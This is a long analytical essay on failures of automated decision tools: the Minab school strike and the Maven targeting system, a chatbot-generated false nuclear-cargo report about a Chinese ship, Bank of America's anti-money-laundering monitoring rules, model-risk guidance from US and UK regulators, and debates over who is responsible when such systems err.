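In March, officials briefed on the early findings told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and that it was probably the kind of human error common in war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, made the same case for the news site Semafor. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the analysts who compile target lists. They said the base had probably been on such a list for years, whereas the military uses AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI probably would not have made this mistake, because an internet search or a closer look at the satellite images could have revealed the school.

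Officials who had worked on the inquiry later told Bloomberg that reliance on AI was one of several causes. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts can all be largely true, because they describe different parts of the failure. No one claims that Maven mislabelled the school. Albergotti's sources explain where the wrong label came from, while the officials from the inquiry explain why nobody corrected it before the missiles were launched. The officials are the better witnesses on the second point, because Albergotti's sources mostly described how targeting normally works and did not know what checks Centcom had made at Minab. But "relied too much" is the judgement of anonymous officials, and nobody outside the government can read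 their full report.

Palantir is probably right about its contract. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that people who use such tools often expect things that the contract does not cover. A program can therefore work as specified and still contribute to a disaster if its users stop making a check because they wrongly believe the program makes it. The claim that no evidence points to the software is harder to judge while the evidence remains secret.

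The armed forces have made this mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified it. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the airstrike killed three people. Maven was clearly not necessary for an error like the one at Minab, but it could still make such errors more frequent without adding any of its own:

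mistaken strikes = targets × share wrongly listed × share of wrong listings that review misses

The shares in the table are invented.

| Targets | Wrongly listed | Missed by review | Mistaken strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% | 1 |

In the second row, the force strikes ten times as many targets as in the first and makes ten times as many mistakes, although its data and reviewers are just as good. In the third row, reviewers miss more because they expect the software to catch errors. The last row shows how much a cleaner database would help, but the North Korean update showed that cleaning one is slow. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's first director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a moribund career and said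 that even in 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

### What Claude did in Maven

Claude, Anthropic's language model, had been part of Maven since late 2024. Reports of its role in the Iran war differ. The New York Times wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Albergotti described it as scanning and summarising documents.

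Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, gives it a larger role, writing that commanders could use the combined system to list radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, rank them by importance, and get new lists after each round of strikes. The Decoder goes further, writing that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of sets of strike coordinates that day.

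Some of this disagreement is about wording. If an officer asks for naval sites in southern Iran and Claude returns 40 entries from a database, one reporter might write that it suggested 40 targets, and another that it only searched a list. The distinction matters for Minab because a model that retrieved the site from existing records would have repeated a human mistake, whereas one that judged the building to be military from satellite images would have made a new one. The public evidence supports retrieval, because the wrong label was years older than Claude.

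No public account establishes whether anyone used Claude on the Minab file. If someone did, it is unknown which documents the model received and whether any of them mentioned a school. A summary of the DIA's entry alone would presumably have called the site a naval facility. Given the 2019 remark or the school's website, a language model could probably have pointed out the contradiction, but only if someone had connected those sources and asked it to look for discrepancies.

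The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic from supplying the armed forces, because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Klare reports that the Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and others to replace Anthropic. Changing the model would not correct an entry in MIDB.

### Checks added after the strike

Palantir has since added to Maven roughly the check that some Centcom staff thought it already had. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software now rechecks the intelligence behind a target, searches for reasons to rule the target out, and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies but did not say how many. In June the Pentagon announced its own project, which uses AI agents for similar purposes. Targeting experts have suggested automatically checking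 each target against public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

A comparison of this kind would very likely have caught the error at Minab. It would also take little staff time, even if most of its warnings were false. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets are wrongly listed, and that the check finds 8 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. It would flag about 58 targets, and only about one warning in seven would be right. Reviewing all 58 for half an hour each would take 29 hours and avoid eight mistaken strikes.

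The two wrongly listed sites that the check missed would be in more danger than before. Staff would have some reason to expect Maven to flag stale data, so they may look less carefully at the targets it passes. Missing a wrong listing because Maven did not flag it would be an omission error, the kind that Skitka's training did not reduce. A public map would also not help with a clinic that has never appeared on one. Centcom could measure how often staff miss wrong listings by planting wrongly labelled sites in practice lists.

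### The Chinese ship

The software at Minab passed on a mistake that people had made, but in the other case from the Iran war the mistake began with the machine. CNN revealed that case on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the manifest, or cargo list, of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The analyst asked a chatbot about it. Its answer, which combined public information with secret intercepted signals, was that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product, but the difference may be small. A former senior official said that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing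 lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. That trust made sense when a finished report meant that a trained person had read and weighed the sources. But a chatbot can produce the same headings and measured phrasing in seconds from a false premise. Here, the second use of AI made an error introduced by the first look like an analyst's work. Deloitte's invented references were hard to spot for the same reason.

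The report circulated through the military, where readers had good reason to take it seriously because Washington said it was fighting the war partly to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence and discovered that an analyst had prepared the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false", and CNN was told that it "almost started a war".

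Boarding the ship could have led to a war with China, though that was perhaps not the most likely result. An embarrassing search and a diplomatic protest would also have been serious. The sources agree that the operation was close to happening. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN's questions.

It is not known why officials took that last look. A rule may have required someone to trace the evidence before any boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though late. But if one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may go undetected. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said what checks the report passed before it reached the people planning the operation, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong.

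A claim this unusual needed more checking than most. Ships carrying nuclear weapon components are presumably so rare that, as with missile warnings, even an accurate chatbot's alarms would mostly be false. An alarm about this ship would be more likely to be true if other intelligence already pointed to it, which CNN's account does not rule out. Even then, someone needed to compare the chatbot's answer with the manifest before writing the report.

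One of CNN's sources said that AI tools had produced other false findings elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Officials said that different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the results. Several worried that younger analysts trust the tools too readily, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. More than 1.3 million Pentagon staff used its GenAI.mil service within five months, entering tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts were probably harmless office work, but with so many, even a very rare kind of mistake will happen repeatedly.

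### An inherited error and a new one

The check that would have caught one of these errors could easily have missed the other. An officer who doubted the report about the ship could have gone back to the manifest and seen what it listed. At Minab the source itself was wrong. The DIA entry called the building military, so reading it would have removed an officer's doubt. The officer needed to compare the entry with something independent, such as a recent photograph or the school's website. For the ship, independent evidence might have been hard to get before boarding, since few people outside a ship's crew and its customers know what is in the hold.

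Better models would help with the ship more than with Minab. A more capable chatbot should misread fewer manifests, but it would be just as likely as a weaker one to repeat a wrong database entry unless someone gave it other sources and told it to look for conflicts between them.

Differences in attention may also explain why officials caught one error and not the other. The ship was a single, extraordinary case with obvious diplomatic risks, and people were assigned to think about it that day. Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets, and nothing about its entry looked unusual. This suggests that a human in the loop is more useful for rare decisions that already worry everyone than for routine entries on a long list. Timing also mattered, because commanders can call off a boarding party until it reaches the deck, whereas nobody at Centcom appears to have doubted the Minab target until after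 the missiles had landed.

### The military's case for speed

Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said in March that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had replaced eight or nine separate systems.

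Speed has military value. A force that destroys missile launchers before their crews can fire them protects its own troops and the cities that the missiles would have hit. Using one system instead of nine should also remove some errors, because staff no longer copy coordinates from one program to another. The failure at Minab is partly an argument for more integration, since the 2019 remark was lost between two systems that did not share data.

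The published figures measure how much the armed forces did and how quickly. The White House said they struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. It maintained that all of them were legitimate military targets, which cannot be true if the military's own preliminary finding on Minab is correct. Journalists also documented the destruction of other civilian buildings. If only one target in 1,000 was wrongly listed and struck, there would have been about 13 mistakes, and a commander could truthfully call the system 99.9% accurate.

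Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have caused some horrific accidents but are safer than human drivers overall. The comparison could prove right, but the evidence for the cars comes from counting crashes and miles for both human and automated drivers. For air strikes, the public has a count of targets but no agreed count of mistakes and no comparable figures from before Maven. Centcom could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many of its 13,000 targets were not what its records listed.

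## Automated monitoring in banks and its supervision, 2011 to 2026

Since 2011 American regulators have asked banks to compare a program's output with what turned out to be true, which Centcom has not done publicly for its targets. Banks use models to approve loans and value investments, and automated monitoring to check customers' payments for signs of crime. The monitoring is harder to test, because a lender eventually learns that a borrower has defaulted, but a bank that overlooks a money launderer may never find out.

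### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A model may contain an error, or it may be sound but used for the wrong job. For instance, Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector ranked mortgage borrowers well, but a lender that used it to forecast how many would default in a slump would have been misusing it.

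The regulators expected banks to validate their models. Staff who had not built the model should check that its design made sense and that it still suited the bank's products and customers. They should also compare its predictions with actual results, a step the regulators call outcomes analysis.

Suppose a scoring model predicts that 5% of 2,000 borrowers, or 100 people, will default. If borrowers default independently, the number will rarely fall below 80 or rise above 120. If 160 default, the bank can rule out ordinary bad luck. Either the model is wrong or something has affected many borrowers at once, and in both cases the bank should stop relying on the 5% prediction.

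Under SR 11-7, banks were to review each model at least once a year. The regulators considered validation especially important in good times, when estimates can become too optimistic and the data contain few bad outcomes, as the rating agencies' mortgage data did before 2008.

The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) made "effective challenge" its guiding principle, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. This requires the right incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has a reason to approve it, one without technical knowledge may miss its flaws, and one without authority may find a flaw that the bank then ignores.

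Regulators warned that people who use a model are less likely to question it when the result suits them. JPMorgan's traders, for example, had little reason to look for the spreadsheet error that halved their reported risk in 2012.

### SR 26-2 and the new definition of a model

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation, outcomes analysis and effective challenge, but drops the yearly minimum for reviews. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance is not enforceable, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely.

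The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks have to choose their own controls for them. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. It said the regulators would soon ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

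The definition of a model also became narrower. The 2011 definition included methods that relied on expert judgement, provided the output was a number. The 2026 definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The table applies both definitions to programs that the invented card issuer might use.

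| Program | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules that recommend approval or refusal | Probably not a model, since the output isn't a number | Not a model if no such theory lies behind the rules |
| Risk points that experts assign and the program adds up | A model | Depends on whether there is a theory behind the points |
| A formula fitted to past defaults | A model | A model, if complex enough |

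A classic expert system belongs in the first row. Even in 2011 the regulators probably did not count it as a model, but they still said that such qualitative methods should have "a rigorous control process". The second row has changed more. The issuer's first rule treats a purchase as unusual if it costs more than four times the cardholder's monthly average. The rule has some statistical basis if an analyst chose four because defaults rose sharply above that level, but none if a manager chose it because it sounded about right. Under the new test, the issuer has a better argument for leaving the manager's rule out of model validation, although that rule needs testing more than the analyst's does.

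The exclusion has a practical purpose. A large bank has a great many spreadsheets and simple programs, and treating each one as a model would leave validators less time for those that could cause serious losses. Anyone can read a fixed rule, and a bank's ordinary software tests can show whether the program follows it. But those tests won't show whether the rule is a bad one, like the rule that stopped a cardholder from buying a $12 paperback.

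### Bank of America's alerts

In October 2026 Bank of America received one of the largest penalties in the US Treasury's history, partly because of badly chosen monitoring rules. American law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. On 13 October FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted wilfully breaking this law between January 2018 and July 2025. That sum includes $750 million due to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the largest penalty in that agency's history. The bank also paid $11.6 million to settle 475 apparent violations of sanctions.

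*What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026) reports that the monitoring systems followed fixed rules and that it is unclear whether they used AI. Citing the OCC's order, it adds that from 2019 to 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity its system had captured. In 2024 the bank had a backlog of 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned.

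Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) draws on FinCEN's order to describe the main system, Event Processor. It assigned points to each alert, grouped the alerts by customer, and opened a case when a group reached 20 points within 13 months. Managers and other staff originally set this threshold by judgement, and it stayed in place until December 2023. Some high-risk factors earned only one point, so a customer who triggered nothing else would have needed 20 such alerts to reach an investigator.

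When the bank tested groups that scored just below 20, between 38% and 45% of them deserved a report. A bank should investigate whenever the chance of finding something, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the cost of looking, which is the same reasoning a lender uses to set its cut-off. A bank that ignores groups with a 40% chance is treating the harm of a missed report as smaller than the cost of two and a half investigations. The law doesn't allow this, because a bank has to report suspicious activity even when finding it is expensive.

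After lowering the threshold, the bank reviewed old alerts and found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion. It expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more staff, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. That is roughly one investigation per additional employee each working day. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars by not doing this work earlier.

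### How one clearance became a rule

Crowley and Priamursky describe two further design faults. If an analyst had cleared an alert as a false alarm, the system automatically released later payments that matched the same criteria, and it did so with no written explanation.

Suppose 100 customers each try to send one illicit payment a week for 50 weeks. Every payment triggers an alert, analysts wrongly clear 10% of the payments they review, and the bank blocks a customer as soon as an analyst recognises a payment as illicit. If analysts review each payment separately, about 11 get through: 10 in the first week, 1 in the second and almost none afterwards. If the system instead applies a customer's first clearance to later payments, the 10 customers wrongly cleared in the first week get all 50 of their payments through, 500 in total.

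| | Illicit payments released if the bank blocks customers it catches | Illicit payments released if it stops only the payment it catches |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst reviews every payment | 11 | 500 |
| The system reuses each clearance indefinitely | 500 | about 4,100 |
| Each clearance expires after ten payments | 111 | about 2,500 |

The last column is worse because a correct decision stops only one payment, while a wrong one releases every later payment from that customer without review. An analyst who keeps reviewing the same customer will eventually make a mistake. After k weekly alerts, the chance that a customer's payments are no longer reviewed is 1 − 0.9^k, which is 65% after ten weeks and over 99% after fifty.

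These figures assume that each clearance applies to only one customer. If the system matched payments by amount and destination, for example, one mistake could also release other customers' payments.

The feature had the sensible purpose of sparing honest customers whose names resemble one on a watchlist from waiting for an analyst every payday. An expiry date keeps most of that benefit, because the analyst reviews only one payment in ten. It also prevents most of the damage, provided the bank blocks the customers it catches.

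The bank could also check its analysts' work by sampling released payments instead of the analysts' decisions. A 1% sample of decisions has a 1% chance of including any particular mistake. If that mistake has released 50 payments, a 1% sample of released payments has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them.

The other fault was that the bank had set some risk factors to zero for certain "exempt" customers, presumably those it could leave out of its routine reports on large cash transactions. The factors set to zero included those for cash machines and for structuring, which means splitting up transactions to stay below a reporting threshold.

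In a points system, a weight of zero is far more drastic than a low one, because repeated signs never add up. Suppose the system opens a case at 20 points, a customer's other alerts total 14, and each sign of structuring normally adds 3. Two signs are enough to open a case, but if each adds nothing, the total is still 14 after two hundred of them. Being excused from one kind of report is a poor reason to ignore evidence of a crime, so the exemption should have affected only that report.

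### The tests that changed nothing

Crowley and Priamursky argue that if a tool with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry even greater risks. That may be true, but the bank's problem was not unreadable reasoning, since its validators repeatedly reported that the weights were wrong and that groups below the threshold deserved investigation. In 2021 the bank adjusted the weights but lowered them on balance, in an exercise it described as "case load reduction".

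In 2023 a test again found gaps in the system. The bank's global head of financial crimes at the time told a senior manager to repeat the test, and the second test concluded that the system was "working as intended". Under SR 11-7, the 2011 standard that applied throughout this period, the validators had the competence to find the fault but lacked the influence to get it fixed.

Staff who looked at individual customers had the same difficulty. From October 2020 to May 2025, two online car auction businesses received more than 680,000 money orders, in about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The groups averaged about $3,000, and many came to just under $3,000, the amount at which a bank must identify the buyer. Event Processor monitored such deposits only to a limited extent. In 2022 compliance staff recommended closing the account of one of the businesses, but its relationship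 managers called the business "a large and valued client", and the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead.

For several years, more than a third of the bank's investigations began with a subpoena, a police inquiry or some other outside event. A bank can use such inquiries to estimate how much its own system misses. If the police ask about 100 customers and the system had already flagged 40 of them, it may be catching about 40% of the cases of that kind. The estimate is rough, because the police may tend to notice different crimes from those the software looks for, but it needs no new data and does not depend on the judgement of the people who set the weights.

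Bank of America told reporters that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to Business Today's *Bank of America hit by $1.2 billion penalty*. Regulators objected to how the bank had set up and staffed the technology. The OCC had ordered the bank in December 2024 to correct unsafe practices in monitoring, staffing, internal audit and training, and more than a year later found that it was still failing to escalate alerts.

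Other firms had similar trouble. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage arm, had delegated most of its monitoring to Event Processor, and the SEC fined it over missed reports, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. Willkie (2026), a law firm, describes an OCC order against another bank, whose controls had not kept up with its growth since 2020. The OCC criticised an automated process there that closed a very high percentage of alerts. Most alerts are false, so a high percentage does not by itself show that the process is failing. To tell whether it works, a bank has to investigate a random sample of the alerts it closed.

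### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, a framework for examiners reviewing how banks use "super intelligence". The term usually means AI far more capable than any person, but here it covers everything a federal statute calls artificial intelligence, including an office chatbot. An executive order President Trump issued in late September, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, had required agencies to use the term. The framework deals mainly with generative AI and agents, which SR 26-2 had left out in April.

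The OCC tells examiners to judge a system by what happens if it fails rather than by how sophisticated it is. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes an example in which a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) sets out the four tiers, which are illustrative rather than fixed.

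| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts with some autonomy; serious effects that are hard to reverse | Making payments, deciding on credit in real time, releasing payments held for suspected fraud |
| 2, high | Acts, or weighs heavily in a decision, while a person monitors it | Helping to assess loans, writing to customers, settling money-laundering alerts |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summarising documents for a credit decision |
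| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Answering general questions from staff |

Bank of America's systems were simple, but they did a great deal of damage because they could release a payment or leave a customer uninvestigated without a person's approval. For a classic expert system too, consequences are a better guide to risk than technique. The two American documents don't fit together well here, because the April guidance covers a program partly based on how it works. A fixed-rule program with no theory behind it could fall outside that guidance and, if examiners don't think of it as AI, get little attention under the November framework either.

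A tool's tier also depends on what people do in practice. A tool that settles alerts belongs in a lower tier if someone must approve each result, but that person may approve everything. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click". Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that, for uses with serious consequences, examiners may ask whether the reviewer has enough information, authority and practical ability to step in. A bank can't establish this from approval records alone, and would learn more by planting alerts with known answers.

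The framework also says that testing a model once may not be enough, since a supplier can change the model or staff can change its instructions. The problem is older than AI. Event Processor's threshold stayed at 20 while the bank's customers and their crimes changed.

The OCC's AI supervisory framework is not binding. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that it has no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed set of controls for any tier. The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Under standards that took effect on 2 November, OCC examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand for correction, only for an actual violation of law or an imprudent practice that poses a material financial risk.

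### Flexible guidance or binding rules

The first argument for flexibility is that banks differ. A small lender that buys one credit model from a supplier does not need the validation department of a bank with thousands of models. The second is that detailed rules go out of date. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article critical of SR 26-2, concedes that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing their careful use. The Financial Services Forum, the trade group for the largest banks, objected to a different OCC standard on similar grounds in *Forum Calls for Rescission of Standards*, arguing that overly prescriptive requirements can fragment risk management.

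Bank of America's history partly supports them. Firms can satisfy a checklist without changing anything important, and a rule requiring the bank to test Event Processor would have achieved little because the bank did test it.

But the same history also weakens the case for voluntary guidance. The validators could not make the bank act on their findings, and they have nothing to cite if the regulator promises not to criticise departures from the guidance. The American Banker article accepts that the old framework didn't fit language models, but objects that the regulators removed it without replacing it. It adds that the Government Accountability Office had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite being called guidance, which may be why banks took it seriously.

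FinCEN could punish Bank of America because the law requires banks to report suspicious activity. But punishment is a slow substitute for supervision, and this penalty came almost nine years after the first violations it covers. It may also deter less than its size suggests. If a bank saves $400 million by understaffing its investigations and risks a $1.2 billion penalty, it gains on average as long as the chance of being penalised is below one in three.

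A short binding rule could avoid most of the objections to detailed ones. Regulators could let banks choose their own methods but require them to record every failed test of an important system, whether or not the system counts as a model. This would leave evidence if a bank repeated a test until it passed. For each failure, the bank would have to either fix the fault or have someone independent of the business explain in writing why it was not fixed.

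The United Kingdom has gone some way in this direction. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published principles on model risk in 2023 that took effect in May 2024. They apply to fewer firms than SR 11-7 did, only those with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. But they cover more kinds of program, because they define models to include those whose output isn't a number. The regulator also asks firms to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that aren't models but have a material effect on decisions. It also asks them to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk as a whole.

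The British principles are also supervisory expectations rather than detailed law, but the regulator has not promised to overlook departures from them. A British bank that relied heavily on a large set of expert rules would have to consider whether to validate them. An American bank with the same rules might well validate them, but SR 26-2 gives it little reason to consider doing so.

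## Who is responsible when a machine's advice is wrong

British regulators expect a bank to name a senior manager responsible for its models. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be held responsible for certain machines, because nobody has enough control over what they do. They call this the responsibility gap.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which deals with machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. The argument runs roughly like this:

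1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control to change it.
2. With some learning machines, neither the maker nor the user can foresee or control the behaviour, because it depends on what the machine has learned in use.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm such a machine does.

Matthias expected society to keep using these machines, and therefore to face harms that its existing ideas of responsibility could not deal with.

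Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) extended the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that it could act unexpectedly, and the commander never ordered the attack. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow added the premise that an army fights justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths it causes, and concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

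Few of the failures described so far fit either argument. Bank of America's points system and Knight Capital's old trading function followed fixed instructions that staff could have read, and an officer had to approve every strike planned with Maven. Language models are closer to the machines Matthias describes, because nobody can read their weights as rules.

The usual reply is that people can be responsible for choosing and supervising a machine even if they can't foresee everything it does. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that commanders who decide where to send an autonomous weapon, and within what limits, share responsibility for what it does, much as they do for what their soldiers do. Sven Nyholm made the related argument in 2018 that people set the goals such machines pursue, and can watch the machines and switch them off.

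Suppose a buyer's tests show that 10% of a model's recommendations are wrong, and that the errors are independent. If an officer approves 20 recommendations without checking them, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The officer could easily have foreseen that at least one would probably be wrong, even without being able to foresee which. The same reasoning applies to a buyer who never ran the tests and a designer who knew that the training data was poor.

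The reply is weaker when a machine fails in a new way that no reasonable test would have revealed, and perhaps nobody is to blame then. But careful soldiers also make unavoidable mistakes, and few people conclude that armies should not use soldiers, so Sparrow's added premise seems too strong. The law can also make an institution pay without finding anyone at fault.

A more common difficulty is that many people each contribute a little to the mistake. Before the strike on the school in Minab, staff left a database entry uncorrected, planners worked without the specialists in civilian harm, and the Defense Secretary had already cut those specialists' numbers. Most of the people involved could plausibly blame someone else.

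### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish was more worried that blame would fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the nearest human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame, even if that person had little control, and so protect the system's reputation. A car's crumple zone similarly absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

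One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators took this to mean that a valve had closed. But the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, which was stuck open. The operators did make mistakes, but the panel had misled them.

The banking and military cases only partly support Elish. Stanislav Petrov, who correctly dismissed a false missile warning, received a reprimand over his logbook. After the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for an arms agency in 1999, it dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. The captain of USS Gettysburg lost his command after weeks of equipment failures on the ship, although his crew had also skipped checks. But the Navy punished nobody for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, and the SEC fined Knight Capital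 rather than the technician who missed the eighth server.

In this handful of cases, operators were most exposed to punishment where no outside body could penalise the institution. Financial regulators can fine a firm without deciding which employee made the mistake. Armed forces have no equivalent regulator, so when they punish anyone, it tends to be an individual.

### Rules that require a human reviewer

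Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by a machine alone, some stated that officials could overrule the machine, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

Green objected that people mostly can't do the reviewing these policies require, which fits the experiments on automation bias. The policies can then do harm by making a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system goes wrong, the agency can blame the reviewer who was supposed to catch the error.

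Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A bank could meet the second requirement fairly easily, because it has thousands of old cases to test its reviewers on. An armed force would find it harder, since its systems are secret and it has few realistic cases. It could still test its reviewers in exercises and report the results to a legislative committee.

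Reviewers can be useful even if Green is right. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after they looked again at the chatbot's report. An institution can keep its reviewers without treating their presence as proof that a system is safe.

### The law in three fields

The law already assigns duties to banks, directors and armed forces, though it enforces them very differently.

| | Banks | Directors of Delaware companies | Armed forces |
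|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Obey banking law, whatever software they use | Stay informed, act in good faith and oversee major risks | Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military |
| Who usually pays | The bank | Often nobody; sometimes insurers, in a settlement | Sometimes the state, often voluntarily |
| When an individual is liable | Depends on the country; in Britain, a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps | Mostly for bad faith or disloyalty | For a war crime, usually intent or knowledge; for dereliction of duty, neglect can be enough |

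A bank that buys a model keeps its legal duties, as American regulators confirmed in joint guidance in 2023. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms remain fully responsible for obeying the law when they buy technology services.

Regulators can also penalise both a bank and its partner. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of Apple Card customers' disputes to Goldman Sachs, and that the bank had mishandled many of those it received. The bureau ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty and Goldman Sachs $45 million.

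In Britain, individuals can be liable too. In 2018 the bank TSB moved to a new computer system, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to supervise the supplier properly. The case did not involve a learning machine, but it is a practical answer to Matthias because the regulator had to show only that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready, not that he could have foreseen each fault.

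### Directors

Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, staff, or an outside expert the company chose with reasonable care. The statute refers to the outside expert as a "person", so a director who relied directly on a chatbot might have no protection. The protection would probably still cover a director who relied on a finance chief who had used the same chatbot. Delaware's courts do not appear to have settled either question.

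Directors must also inform themselves before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent because they approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study or a copy of the agreement. A board that accepted a model's valuation without asking how the model reached it would be open to much the same criticism. But Delaware later let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The investment firm whose directors agreed not to invest without the VITAL program's support would have raised a further problem under Delaware law, which lets directors take advice but not give up their own judgement.

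The duty to oversee is also hard to enforce. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions. The court dismissed the case because the bank had a reporting system. Directors are liable if they never try to set up such a system, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Bank of America's directors would probably not be liable unless someone showed that they had been told about the failed tests of its monitoring system and had deliberately done nothing.

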